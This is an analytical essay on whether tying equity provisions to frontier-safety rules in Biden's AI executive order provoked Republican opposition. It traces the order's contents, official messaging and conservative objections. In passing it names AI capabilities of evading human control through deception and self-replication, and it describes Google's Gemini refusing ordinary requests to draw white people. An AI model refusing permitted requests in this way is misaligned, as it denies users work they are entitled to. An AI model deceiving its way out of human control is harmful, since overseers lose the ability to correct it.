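# Did Tying AI Rules to Equity Goals Turn Republicans Against AI Safety?

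## The Biden order and the two kinds of AI rule it contained

Presidents have set much of US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on these orders, and a later president can change or withdraw them with a signature. The most ambitious one on AI was Executive Order 14110 (the Biden order), which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It assigned tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). The tasks covered subjects as varied as bioweapons, visas, tenant screening and patents.

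Some people who work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI now think Biden's order hurt their cause because it was too broad, combining two kinds of rule.

Equity provisions deal with discrimination, bias or unequal effects on social groups. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applicants and was trained on records of the employer's past hires. If those hires were mostly men, the software may rank women lower because of details that are more common in women's CVs, even though nobody intended this. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, counts such hiring algorithms among the harms that critics had described long before chatbots.

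Frontier-safety rules apply to the most capable AI models and deal with catastrophic harm from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The standard example is a person with no laboratory training who uses a powerful model to learn how to make a pathogen, when his lack of knowledge would otherwise have stopped him.

The two kinds of rule also differ in whom they protect and whom they regulate. A hiring tool can be small and cheap, the people it harms are identifiable, and civil-rights law already forbids much of the harm, so the rule applies mostly to the employer who uses the tool. In the weapon case, the harm has yet to happen and could affect anyone, and the rule applies to the company that builds the model. A model can also pass one kind of test and fail the other, as Wang points out by comparing a White House blueprint on AI rights with a California bill on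 catastrophic risk.

### The frontier-safety rules

Most of these are in Section 4, and the one that affected AI companies most directly was a reporting requirement. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". Roughly, that means a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that does well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do well at them. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through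 deception. A model with such abilities counted even if it had safeguards that made it refuse to discuss, for example, nerve agents.

Such companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, as well as the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it) and how they protected them.

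A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities, which is presumably why the order also includes a proxy that anyone can calculate in advance. Until Commerce wrote a better test, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though a real training run would take longer because clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

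The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. At the signing, in Biden and Harris's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden described it as a power for the most urgent moments, such as war or making COVID vaccines. He also said he would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them. The order's actual requirements were much weaker. Companies had to tell the government what they were training and share their test results, but the order set no standard that a model must meet and did not let Commerce block a release. An opponent who relied on the speech would have thought the order created a licensing system, but it was closer to a filing requirement.

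The order gave the testing work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming and to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary handbook for organisations that build or use AI, to generative models. It also had to start developing benchmarks for AI abilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The guidelines were not binding by themselves, but once NIST had finished them, companies would have to follow them when reporting red-team results.

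Other parts of Section 4 also fit the label. Biden told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats. He told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Under a separate emergency-powers law, cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines.

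Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London two days after the order, which people often credit with creating the institute but which does not mention it. The Department of Commerce (2023) placed the institute inside NIST to support the work the order had assigned to the department, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. After a year, the institute had a consortium of about 280 members, testing agreements with leading AI companies and one completed test of a new model before its release. The Trump administration renamed the institute in 2025.

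From the start, the institute's remit included both safety testing and work on discrimination, so anyone who disliked one would find it in the same office as the other. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would evaluate models for "dangerous capabilities" and write technical guidance for regulators on watermarking, privacy, transparency and "harmful algorithmic discrimination".

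### The equity provisions

Section 7 is titled "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". It required the Attorney General to report on the use of AI in criminal justice, including sentencing, parole, predictive policing and forensic analysis. The Department of Health and Human Services had to publish a plan for the automated systems that states use in public benefits, including analysis of whether those systems reach "equitable and just outcomes". In the part on the wider economy, the Secretary of Labor had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. That part also covered tenant screening and online advertising for housing and credit, and it encouraged two financial regulators to consider requiring the firms they oversee to check their lending models for bias against protected groups.

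Nearly all of this consists of guidance, reports and encouragement, and it rests on discrimination law that Congress passed long before. It was legally milder than the reporting duty, but its vocabulary set it apart. In Section 2, which lists eight principles for federal AI policy, Biden wrote that AI policies must be consistent with his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights", and he cited his February 2023 order on racial equity among the steps he was building on.

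That vocabulary also appears outside Section 7. The health department's strategic plan had to cover "equity principles" in medical AI. Guidance for agencies' own use of AI had to include assessing and mitigating disparate impacts, which occur when a practice harms one group more than another, whatever the intent. The task force on recruiting AI staff had to circulate best practices on diversity and inclusion, and the director of the Gender Policy Council got a seat on the new White House AI Council. Most parts of the order contain some equity language, with the notable exception of Section 4, which uses neither "equity" nor "bias."

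### How much of the order each kind fills, and whether they depended on each other

The order runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Section 4 takes up about a quarter of them and Section 7 about a tenth.

Page counts overstate the order's focus on frontier safety, though, because Section 4 also covers the labelling of AI-generated images, the security of public data and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The reporting duty and its thresholds take up less than a page. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), splits the order into 150 requirements and puts 23 of them, or 15 percent, under safety testing, infrastructure and cybersecurity, and weapons risks combined. The largest single topic was hiring AI specialists into government, with 21. Equity and civil rights were also among the large topics. *By the Numbers* warns that such counts treat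 small and huge tasks alike.

Frontier-safety rules fill an estimated 15 to 25 percent of the order, and equity provisions fill about a tenth, or somewhat more if the scattered clauses are counted. Well over half of the text concerns neither.

No clause made either kind of rule depend on the other. A developer's duty to report did not depend on testing for bias, and the Labor Department could issue its hiring guidance before NIST finished its red-team work. The order lacks a severability clause, the standard provision that keeps the rest of a legal text in effect if one part is struck down, but a later president could have revoked Section 7 and kept Section 4 without one.

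There are looser links, and a critic who calls the two entangled has something to point to:

- Biden told agencies to adhere to all eight principles, safety and equity included, in whatever they did under the order. The instruction has a softener ("as appropriate"), but the line-by-line tracker from Stanford HAI lists it as an ongoing requirement on every federal agency.
- In the definition of red-teaming, "harmful or discriminatory outputs" appear among the flaws that testers look for. Since companies would have to report red-team results on NIST's terms, NIST could in principle have asked frontier developers for bias tests too. The interim list, which applied until NIST finished, contained no such test. It covered biological weapons, software exploits, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication.
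- NIST's Risk Management Framework does double duty. Biden named it in Section 2 among the steps already taken on equity, and in Section 4 he made it a starting point for the safety guidelines.

These are thin threads, and a redraft of a few lines would have cut them.

### Harris and the "full spectrum"

Officials tied equity and safety together much more closely when they described the order. People in this debate use "coupling" to mean putting equity provisions and frontier-safety rules in the same order, agency, bill or public message, and the public messages from the week of the signing are the clearest case. The White House's fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with a single sentence that promises new safety standards, privacy, equity and civil rights, and help for consumers and workers.

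Harris went further in a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, during a visit for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit. Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether harms already under way were not also existential for the people they hit: an old man who loses his health plan to a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She said that to define AI safety, "we must consider and address the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and "our most vulnerable populations".

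*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) passed on to the rest of the press a background note from Harris's office. Officials there presented the speech as a reply to the many people in the debate who wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats". They said Harris believed that governments "can and must address both categories of harm".

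Harris's London speech probably matters more to the question of backlash than the layout of the order. The order put safety in Section 4 and equity in Section 7, so a reader could tell them apart. Under Harris's definition, a rule against biased facial recognition is an AI safety rule, and a listener who took that definition literally would expect any "AI safety" measure from the Biden White House to contain both kinds of rule. It is unclear, however, how many legislators noticed the speech.

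### Objections from the ethics side

Researchers and campaigners who focus on AI's present harms are often grouped under AI ethics, and those who focus on catastrophic risk under AI safety or alignment. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call the picture of two hostile camps a caricature, with many people in between and a good deal of agreement on regulation. They grant that the dispute is real enough to affect who trusts whom. Part of the dispute is over the word "safety". They point out that reserving the word for human extinction implies that a biased police algorithm is not a safety issue for the people it misidentifies. This is roughly the argument for what Harris did.

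Others on the ethics side rejected the word "safety". In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), writing as policy director of the research group Data & Society, called Harris's definition smart politics. Politicians were eager to join the two sides, he wrote, and "safe AI" could unite them. But he thought this would hurt his own side. He argued that once discrimination becomes a safety problem, the remedies shrink to audits, standards and reporting requirements, and nobody asks whether companies should be collecting the data or weakening workers in the first place. As a precedent, he cited the Truman administration's "right to safety" for Black Americans, which, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's account, did more to modernise police bureaucracy than to change anything structural. He advised people who care about AI's real-world harms to resist the "safety" label.

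Chen also reports that many groups applauded the order's sections on housing, work and education, so his essay doesn't represent all ethics advocates. Still, it makes it hard to say that ethics advocates in general demanded the coupling. A year later, Wang called "safety" a boundary object, a term that lets different communities work together because each can read its own meaning into it.

### The revocation, and the argument about it

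Donald Trump revoked the entire Biden order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, in one line of a longer order (U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, note). Later that month, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, including its work on both frontier safety and equity (Federal Register, 2025).

The argument is that Republicans disliked the equity provisions, and that this dislike spread to the frontier-safety rules because Biden and Harris had put both in one order and used one word for both. On this account, rules about AI-built weapons, which might have kept support in both parties on their own, were rejected along with rules about biased software.

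## The argument step by step, and who makes it

This argument is a chain of five claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What we should see if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling: policymakers put equity provisions and frontier-safety rules together | The same orders, offices, bills and speeches contain both | Each kind of rule has its own legal texts, offices and spokespeople |
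| Partisan look: the coupling made the package look Democratic | Republicans find rules with equity provisions more partisan than similar rules without them | Republicans find any rule from a Democrat partisan, whatever it contains |
| Opposition: Republicans opposed the package because it looked that way | Their objections mention equity early and often | They object to the cost, to presidential power or to helping China, and equity comes up late or never |
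| Spillover: opposition to the equity provisions carried over to the frontier-safety rules | The Republicans who most dislike the equity provisions also turn against model testing, and use the same words about it | Republicans attack the equity provisions but keep the safety rules, or ignore them |
| Counterfactual: the frontier-safety rules would have fared better alone | Narrow safety bills win more Republican votes than mixed ones, and hostility fades once the equity language is gone | Narrow bills meet the same resistance |

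The documents more or less establish that AI rules were tied to equity goals. If a reader gives each of the other four claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the whole argument has about a 41 percent chance of being right. Few people have defended all five claims in writing. The writers one would expect to make the argument mostly assert only part of it, or a different claim that sounds similar.

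### Who did the coupling

Biden and Harris did some of the coupling, but people disagree about who else did it, and why.

On LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues, one commenter accused people worried about extinction of deliberately blurring the line between that risk and present-day harms because it won them political capital with the left. The commenter cited the Biden order as an example, describing it as largely about discrimination and bias. That description was wrong, but it is mild evidence that the order looked partisan, since even someone who cared about catastrophic risk remembered it as a document about bias. Another commenter gave a more mundane explanation, which was that researchers can't run experiments on catastrophes, so they test a small present-day analogue and mention the catastrophe to explain why the work matters.

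AI companies also did some of the coupling. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model was refusing many requests to draw white people and had produced images of a racially diverse group in Nazi uniforms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, discussed this in *The Gemini Incident Continues* (2024). He agreed with readers who saw it as a failure of "AI ethics", and he called the conflation of ethics with existential risk terrible. He blamed the conflation partly on ordinary corporate habit and partly on "effective accelerationists", who oppose safety rules and want AI built as fast as possible. He thought the accelerationists were mixing up the two in bad faith. So Mowshowitz does assert a coupling, but he doesn't attribute it to the White House.

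Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, changed his vocabulary for a related reason. In a remark that appears with *The Gemini Incident Continues*, he wrote that he had given up on the term "AI safety", or rather had never endorsed it. He thought "AI alignment" was the name worth saving, but he used "AI notkilleveryoneism" when he could, because other people had also taken over "alignment" and used it for systems that "scold users". The new word is clumsy, but nobody can apply it to a biased hiring tool. He was complaining about confusion, and the remark doesn't mention Republicans.

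### How a new subject comes to look partisan

Political scientists start from issue ownership. Voters and legislators associate some subjects with one party and expect that party to care more about them. For example, they associate civil rights with Democrats and border control with Republicans. Neither party owns a new subject such as AI yet, and which one comes to own it depends largely on the older subject people connect it to.

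Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, apply this to early AI laws in state legislatures and list four things that can trigger a partisan split. One is the problem definition, the account of what is wrong that a proposed rule is based on. A legislator who hears that hiring software makes racial bias worse already has a side in that old fight, but she may not have one on whether a new kind of machine might help somebody build a weapon. The other triggers are the policy tool (a mandate divides the parties more than a task force does), the people who speak for the bill, and the policy area it falls under. Advocates can therefore go "subsystem shopping", presenting a bill as part of whichever policy area is most favorable to it, perhaps disaster planning rather than policing.

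On this theory, coupling could well make a package look partisan, because it ties AI to a subject that Democrats own and brings civil-rights groups to the hearing. But frontier-safety rules can set off the same triggers on their own. The Biden order's reporting duty was a federal mandate on private companies under a wartime statute, and Republicans object to mandates on business in many fields unrelated to race. Jacobson and colleagues give several reasons why the early bipartisan period ended: AI became attached to subjects that one party owns, lobbyists became better coordinated, and legislators moved from mild measures to tougher ones. Coupling would explain the first of these but not the other two.

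Voters and legislators also use party cues, signals of which party supports a policy, instead of judging the policy itself. State legislators may vote on hundreds of bills a year, and few have staff who know what a compute threshold is, so it makes sense for them to look at who is sponsoring a bill. An executive order carries about the strongest cue there is, because a president can sign it without agreement from anyone in the other party.

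This is a serious difficulty for the coupling argument. If Biden had signed an order containing only Section 4, Republicans might still have opposed it because it was his. Separating the effect of the equity provisions from the effect of Biden's sponsorship requires comparing rules with the same sponsor but different equity content, or the same content but different sponsors. The order alone provides neither comparison.

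### From experts to party politics

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe policymaking as long quiet stretches interrupted by occasional sudden changes. In the quiet stretches, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles a subject, discusses it in technical terms and changes the rules slightly from year to year. NIST's work on red-teaming guidelines is a good example. A disaster, a new moral framing or a new movement can then pull the subject into general politics, where party leaders and the press fight over it and policy can change fast.

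Gun control shows how the change can happen. Before the 1980s, officials and experts discussed it mostly as a question of crime prevention. At its 1977 convention in Cincinnati, the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and gun control later became one of the most partisan subjects in the country. This doesn't fit the coupling argument especially well, because the decisive change was that an organised opponent chose to make gun laws a matter of identity. It did not need an unpopular second cause in the same bill to do so.

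Opponents often have a reason to make that choice. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the side losing a small fight gains by drawing in bystanders. A company that is losing a technical argument over reporting thresholds might do better by telling a much larger audience that the rules are an attempt to make AI progressive. In that case the equity provisions matter because they make the accusation believable, but the company wanted to defeat the reporting rule anyway.

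*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay, gives a similar account of climate change. Its author thinks that industries threatened by carbon taxes spent decades presenting climate as a left-wing cause, and that the proposed remedies happened to resemble what the left already wanted. In the author's view, climate activists then took positions on so many other causes that sceptical Republicans concluded that supporting climate action meant accepting the rest. The author calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium that hostile actors will actively try to push you out of", and advises AI safety advocates to stop giving those actors material to use against them.

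The essay also usefully distinguishes the politics that AI safety can't avoid, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics". However, its examples of the latter are opinions that safety advocates post online about housing, immigration, feminism or the Middle East. A bias clause in an executive order differs from these because it is at least about AI, which might make it less jarring than a post about zoning, or might make the package deal look more real. The author believes AI safety is starting to look "kind of left-coded", but partly because regulating tech companies sounds left-wing in itself.

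Some readers disagreed. One replied that aversion to the left had hurt the safety community, because safety-minded people without a left-wing suspicion of business went to work for commercial AI labs and helped them race. Another doubted the climate story because prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, were split roughly in half on climate action.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, came closer to the argument about equity. The writer called AI ethics left-coded and thought association with it was one of the most likely ways for AI safety to become partisan in the near term. The writer advised against either joining the ethics movement or appearing to compete with it, yet believed that AI safety had mostly escaped politicization so far. The post refers to the Paris AI summit of early 2025, so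 the writer still saw partisanship as a future danger after Trump had revoked the Biden order.

### Doubts about backlash

"Backlash" usually means that ordinary people turn against a change because it went too far for them. Benjamin Bishin and his co-authors, political scientists who study gay rights in the United States, doubt that this happens as often as commentators assume. In experiments, they found no sign that news of legal gains for gay people made the public more hostile. They propose elite-led mobilization instead, in which leaders and organisations that had opposed the change all along use it to recruit and raise money, and this looks like a public revolt from outside.

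If AI policy works the same way, surveys should find ordinary Republicans fairly unconcerned about equity wording while officials and activists object loudly. The coupling argument could still hold in a modified form, because a president's advisers can end a rule without public support. But the advice to safety advocates would change, since rewording a message for voters would do little good if the opposition came from a few dozen people who had read the order closely and disliked it.

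### Spillover, and a simpler explanation that resembles it

Opposition to the equity provisions is easy to find. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts the Biden order's warning that irresponsible uses of AI had "intensified existing inequities" with Trump's description of the same concern as "toxic diversity, equity, and inclusion ideology" and as the end of AI development. This supports the claim about opposition, but it doesn't show that the opposition led Trump or anyone else to dislike weapons testing.

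The revocation doesn't show spillover either. Suppose Trump's advisers had no opinion about reporting thresholds, hated Section 7, and revoked the whole order because that was quicker than editing it. The frontier-safety rules would then have been lost because of the document they were in, without anyone's view of them changing. One could call this collateral loss. Coupling would still have caused the loss, but a new frontier-safety rule in a separate document should meet little resistance, whereas after spillover it should meet suspicion because people have come to associate "AI safety" with something they dislike.

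Some people on the right kept the two kinds of rule apart. Samuel Hammond, an economist at a right-leaning technology think tank, did so in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), when the Biden order was still in force. He defended using the Defense Production Act to make frontier labs disclose information, and denied that testing requirements for training runs costing over $100 million were a meaningful barrier to new companies. He considered most other proposals for AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. He also called compute thresholds "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets", at least as a temporary measure, and argued that rules based on how people use AI often reach further than rules for particular technologies. Most equity provisions are rules about use. Mowshowitz, replying in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One* (2024), agreed that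 one could be sceptical of most regulation and still find the case for overseeing frontier labs "overwhelming".

Neither of them claimed that the equity provisions had reduced support for the safety rules. Hammond is better evidence for the opposite, since he approved of the reporting duty even though it was in the same order as Section 7. But one think-tank economist is a poor sample of Republicans, and an expert who reads the text is the person least likely to need a cue from a party.

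Republican support for frontier safety may also have been low to begin with. In *Jon Askonas on AI policy in the Trump era* (2024), Lee interviewed Askonas, a politics professor with good connections among Republicans in Washington. Askonas expected a senior policymaker such as JD Vance to name China as the top AI threat, then censorship, then economic disruption, with "AI safety" somewhere below. In his experience, existential risk was not a compelling reason for action in Washington conversations. Equity provisions aren't needed to explain this indifference.

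The censorship fear on that list complicates the argument. People worried that AI would let companies and governments police what people say. That is close to what critics mean by "woke AI", a hostile label for systems or policies said to carry progressive views on race, gender or speech. A politician who sees AI companies' safety teams as censors won't want the government to give those teams more power, even if he has never heard of Section 7. This would be a kind of spillover, but it would come from how chatbots behave, and redrafting the Biden order wouldn't have prevented it.

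### Would the safety rules have done better alone?

In September 2024, Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. Some of the bill's supporters wondered whether they needed more allies. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, publicly asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for an omnibus bill, which would have deliberately coupled the safety rules with union demands and measures on disinformation and AI ethics.

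Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, quoted Wiblin's question in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) and urged the safety community not to do it. He warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause", then conceded that this might even work. His views matter more than most because, according to 80,000 Hours, he later became the main staff writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. But he was warning about a future alliance, not explaining why Republicans had turned against frontier-safety rules. He opposed the alliance because he saw the safety community as broadly friendly to technology and didn't want it to become hostile. He objected to use-based rules mainly because he thought they would impose heavy paperwork on businesses.

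Scott Alexander, a blogger who supported the bill, replied in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* (2024) that the moderate approach had already failed. He wrote that supporters had watered the bill down, but the big tech companies ignored the concessions and predicted disaster anyway. He was willing to look at what socialists would offer and take the better deal. If opponents fight a narrow bill as hard as a broad one, keeping safety rules separate from other causes gains nothing, and the argument's last claim fails. SB 1047 is an imperfect test of this because, by Alexander's account, it already included a progressive group's plan for a public computing cluster, and because a Democratic governor's veto is weak evidence about Republicans.

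There is also an argument that linking AI safety to other concerns helps it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports the AI safety community's old fear that everyday concerns would push extreme risks out of legislation, but suggests that these concerns may be what gets extreme risks considered at all. Its examples include job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. None of these is mainly about unequal treatment of social groups, so a person could accept the argument and still think that equity was the wrong concern to link to AI safety.

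A fair counterfactual has to include the benefits of tying AI rules to equity goals as well as the drawbacks. Even Chen granted that Harris's definition could unite two camps. Without equity provisions, civil-rights groups might have attacked the Biden order as a distraction, and the White House might have issued a weaker one or none. People who make the argument usually assume that the White House would have issued the same safety rules and faced less opposition.

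### The strong version, the weak version and blame

In the strong version of the argument, tying AI rules to equity goals was the main cause of Republican opposition to frontier-safety rules, and most of that opposition would not have arisen without it. In the weak version, it added to opposition that would have existed anyway because of dislike of regulation, industry lobbying, rivalry with China and other causes.

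If Republicans resisted a frontier-safety bill that had no equity content, that is evidence against the strong version, and several such bills would nearly refute it. The weak version is consistent with any number of such bills, so it may be impossible to disprove. Anyone who holds it should be willing to say how large an effect they are claiming, such as a number of votes in a legislature or points in a survey.

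The writers discussed here are committed to the weak version at most. *Second Cause* puts hostile industries first in its account of climate politics and undisciplined activists second. One LessWrong commenter said that people in AI governance had sided with the Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's supporters. That is a strong claim, but it is about choosing a party, which people can do without writing about discrimination. Another commenter replied, doubting that advocates' choices mattered much. This commenter argued that AI will be partisan by 2028 whatever advocates do, because more voters will care about it and American politics sorts whatever voters care about into two sides.

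Another account from the safety community also explains Republican opposition without reference to equity goals. In this account, Democrats tend to worry that AI will let small groups do enormous harm, and want central control to prevent it, while Republicans worry that a few officials or companies will control AI and use it to control everyone else, and want AI spread widely. If this is right, a federal reporting duty would divide the parties on its merits. The account seems too tidy a description of either party, but frontier-safety rules do have political content of their own.

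Whether coupling caused the opposition is a separate question from who is to blame for it. If a landlord evicts a tenant for hanging a flag in the window, the flag is a cause of the eviction, but most people would still blame the landlord. A person could likewise accept all five claims and blame the Republicans who threw out weapons testing because they disliked a section on civil rights. Others would blame the White House for taking a foreseeable risk, or safety advocates for going along with it. A Biden official who believed that faulty facial recognition was putting innocent people in prison had a reason to write Section 7 whatever Republicans thought of it. He might accept the whole causal argument and still not regret including the section.

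## What Republicans said was wrong with the Biden order

If equity goals turned Republicans against the Biden order, their objections should mention equity from the start and frequently. In the almost 15 months before Trump revoked the order, they objected to it in speeches, letters, committee amendments and a party platform. Nearly all their reasons fall into five groups: equity, speech and censorship, the burden on business, executive overreach (a president doing what only Congress should do), and competition with China.

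A politician's stated reason mostly shows what he expects to persuade people. A senator who opposes a reporting rule because companies in his state dislike it will probably talk about innovation or freedom, and he may believe what he says. So a speech about censorship doesn't prove that censorship was the deciding concern, and equity may have mattered even to the signers of a letter that never mentions it. But politicians choose their arguments with some care, so if "the order is woke" had been Republicans' best argument, they should have used it a lot.

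### Censorship and emergency powers

Trump promised to cancel the order on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed it. In the same speech, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he told the crowd that Biden was the real threat to American democracy (CNN, 2023). The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. Just before making these promises, Trump claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted to "weaponizing" AI against citizens for their political speech, according to the Post Millennial, a conservative news site.

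Neither outlet reports any other reason, and this one has little to do with the order. Cancelling a requirement to report training runs wouldn't stop an agency from using AI to monitor social media, and Trump could have banned such monitoring and kept the requirement. He seems to have added Biden's newest AI policy to an existing complaint about censorship.

Conservative policy groups had meanwhile started a different argument about the Defense Production Act, the wartime statute behind the reporting duty. The free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity announced in *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI* (2023) that its foundation was requesting government records on why Biden had invoked emergency powers, and said that AI "is a reality, not an emergency". It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who predicted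 that the order would bring bureaucratic micro-management just as a race with China was beginning.

By late January 2024, the order's first big deadlines were days away. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reported that conservatives were targeting the use of emergency powers to make companies disclose information about their largest projects. Industry advocates also opposed this use of emergency powers. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI.

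This dispute fits poorly with the coupling argument, because the critics attacked the main frontier-safety rule directly, for reasons that would have applied even if the order had no section on civil rights. However, someone could object to the rule's legal basis without objecting to the rule itself, since Congress could have imposed the same duty through an ordinary law. The dispute was still going a year later, when *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, discussed how a president could lawfully apply the Act to AI.

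Another early objection was about the influence of outside groups. In December 2023, the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about how it was carrying out its safety work. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) explains that the committee was worried about research from groups such as RAND, a think tank that had advised the White House on the order and had ties to technology billionaires. This complaint was also about process, but RAND came up again in a much angrier letter the following autumn.

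### The Gemini images and *The Federalist*

Conservatives gained a more vivid complaint in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refused requests to draw white people. Google soon turned off Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Fortune (2025) mentions Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI," and he and other critics could now cite these images as examples.

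Google made Gemini, and nothing in the Biden order told companies how to draw soldiers. NIST didn't publish its main guidance under the order until that July. It was therefore hard to blame Biden for the pictures, but in April *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation*, an article in the conservative online magazine The Federalist, tried to do so.

The article opens with NIST's recent appointment of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once ran a team at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. The writer calls him a leader of effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI catastrophe, and says he sees an even chance that AI will cause human extinction. The writer argues that effective altruists are uniting "a coalition of leftist issues groups" inside the administration, each of which wants power over AI, and that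 the result is political censorship. As proof, the writer points to Gemini, describing the model's ideology as "far-left, anti-white" and saying that Google's own paper on it refers to the Biden order as outlining the standards behind the company's "Responsible AI" team.

The article puts a frontier-safety researcher, the AI Safety Institute and a row about race into one story, and it is an early example of what spillover would look like. But the word "equity" never appears in it, and the "radical ideology" of the headline is mostly effective altruism. The writer gives more space to a draft bill from an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, that would have let a new federal agency seize model weights or halt all frontier development. The writer calls such powers authoritarian and dismisses the fear of extinction as science fiction. Someone with those views would oppose frontier-safety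 rules in any case. The writer uses Gemini to hold safety researchers responsible for something readers had already seen and disliked.

The article also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose money supports much of the AI safety movement, met Biden after spending more than $50 million to elect him. This has nothing to do with equity, but a Republican reader could conclude from it alone that AI safety was a Democratic cause.

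### Three words in the party platform

In July 2024, the Republican Party (2024) devoted two sentences of its platform to AI. It promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. It promised instead to support AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing.

The 2024 Republican platform criticizes the Biden order first for hindering innovation and second for imposing left-wing ideas. It also treats AI as an economic subject, placing it under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space. The platform does attack left-wing ideas about race and gender elsewhere. One of its 20 headline promises is to cut funding for schools that teach critical race theory, while none of the 20 is about AI.

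The phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" is also ambiguous. After Gemini, it most naturally refers to equity, and Gemini may well have influenced the wording, since Trump's reported remarks in Iowa had included nothing like it. But it could also refer to federal control of an industry, which many Republicans would call a radical left-wing idea.

Thierer explained Trump's promise in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. He said Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" by claiming so much authority for himself, and had derailed growing bipartisan momentum for a law. In his account, the order came to look partisan because of who issued it and how. Thierer opposed the order, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he had no obvious reason to leave out equity if he thought it was the cause.

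### Ted Cruz and the AI Safety Institute

Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was the order's most persistent critic in Congress. On 1 July 2024 he wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, that the order would chill innovation and protect established AI companies through burdensome reporting requirements that Congress had never enacted (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He also asked who was paying the staff who carried it out.

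A footnote describes Christiano as a former OpenAI employee who might see confidential data from OpenAI's rivals. *The Federalist* had attacked him for fearing AI too much, but Cruz suspected him of being too close to the companies that build it. Cruz mentioned discrimination only in passing, and even then he turned to speech. He called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing algorithms and perhaps censoring them.

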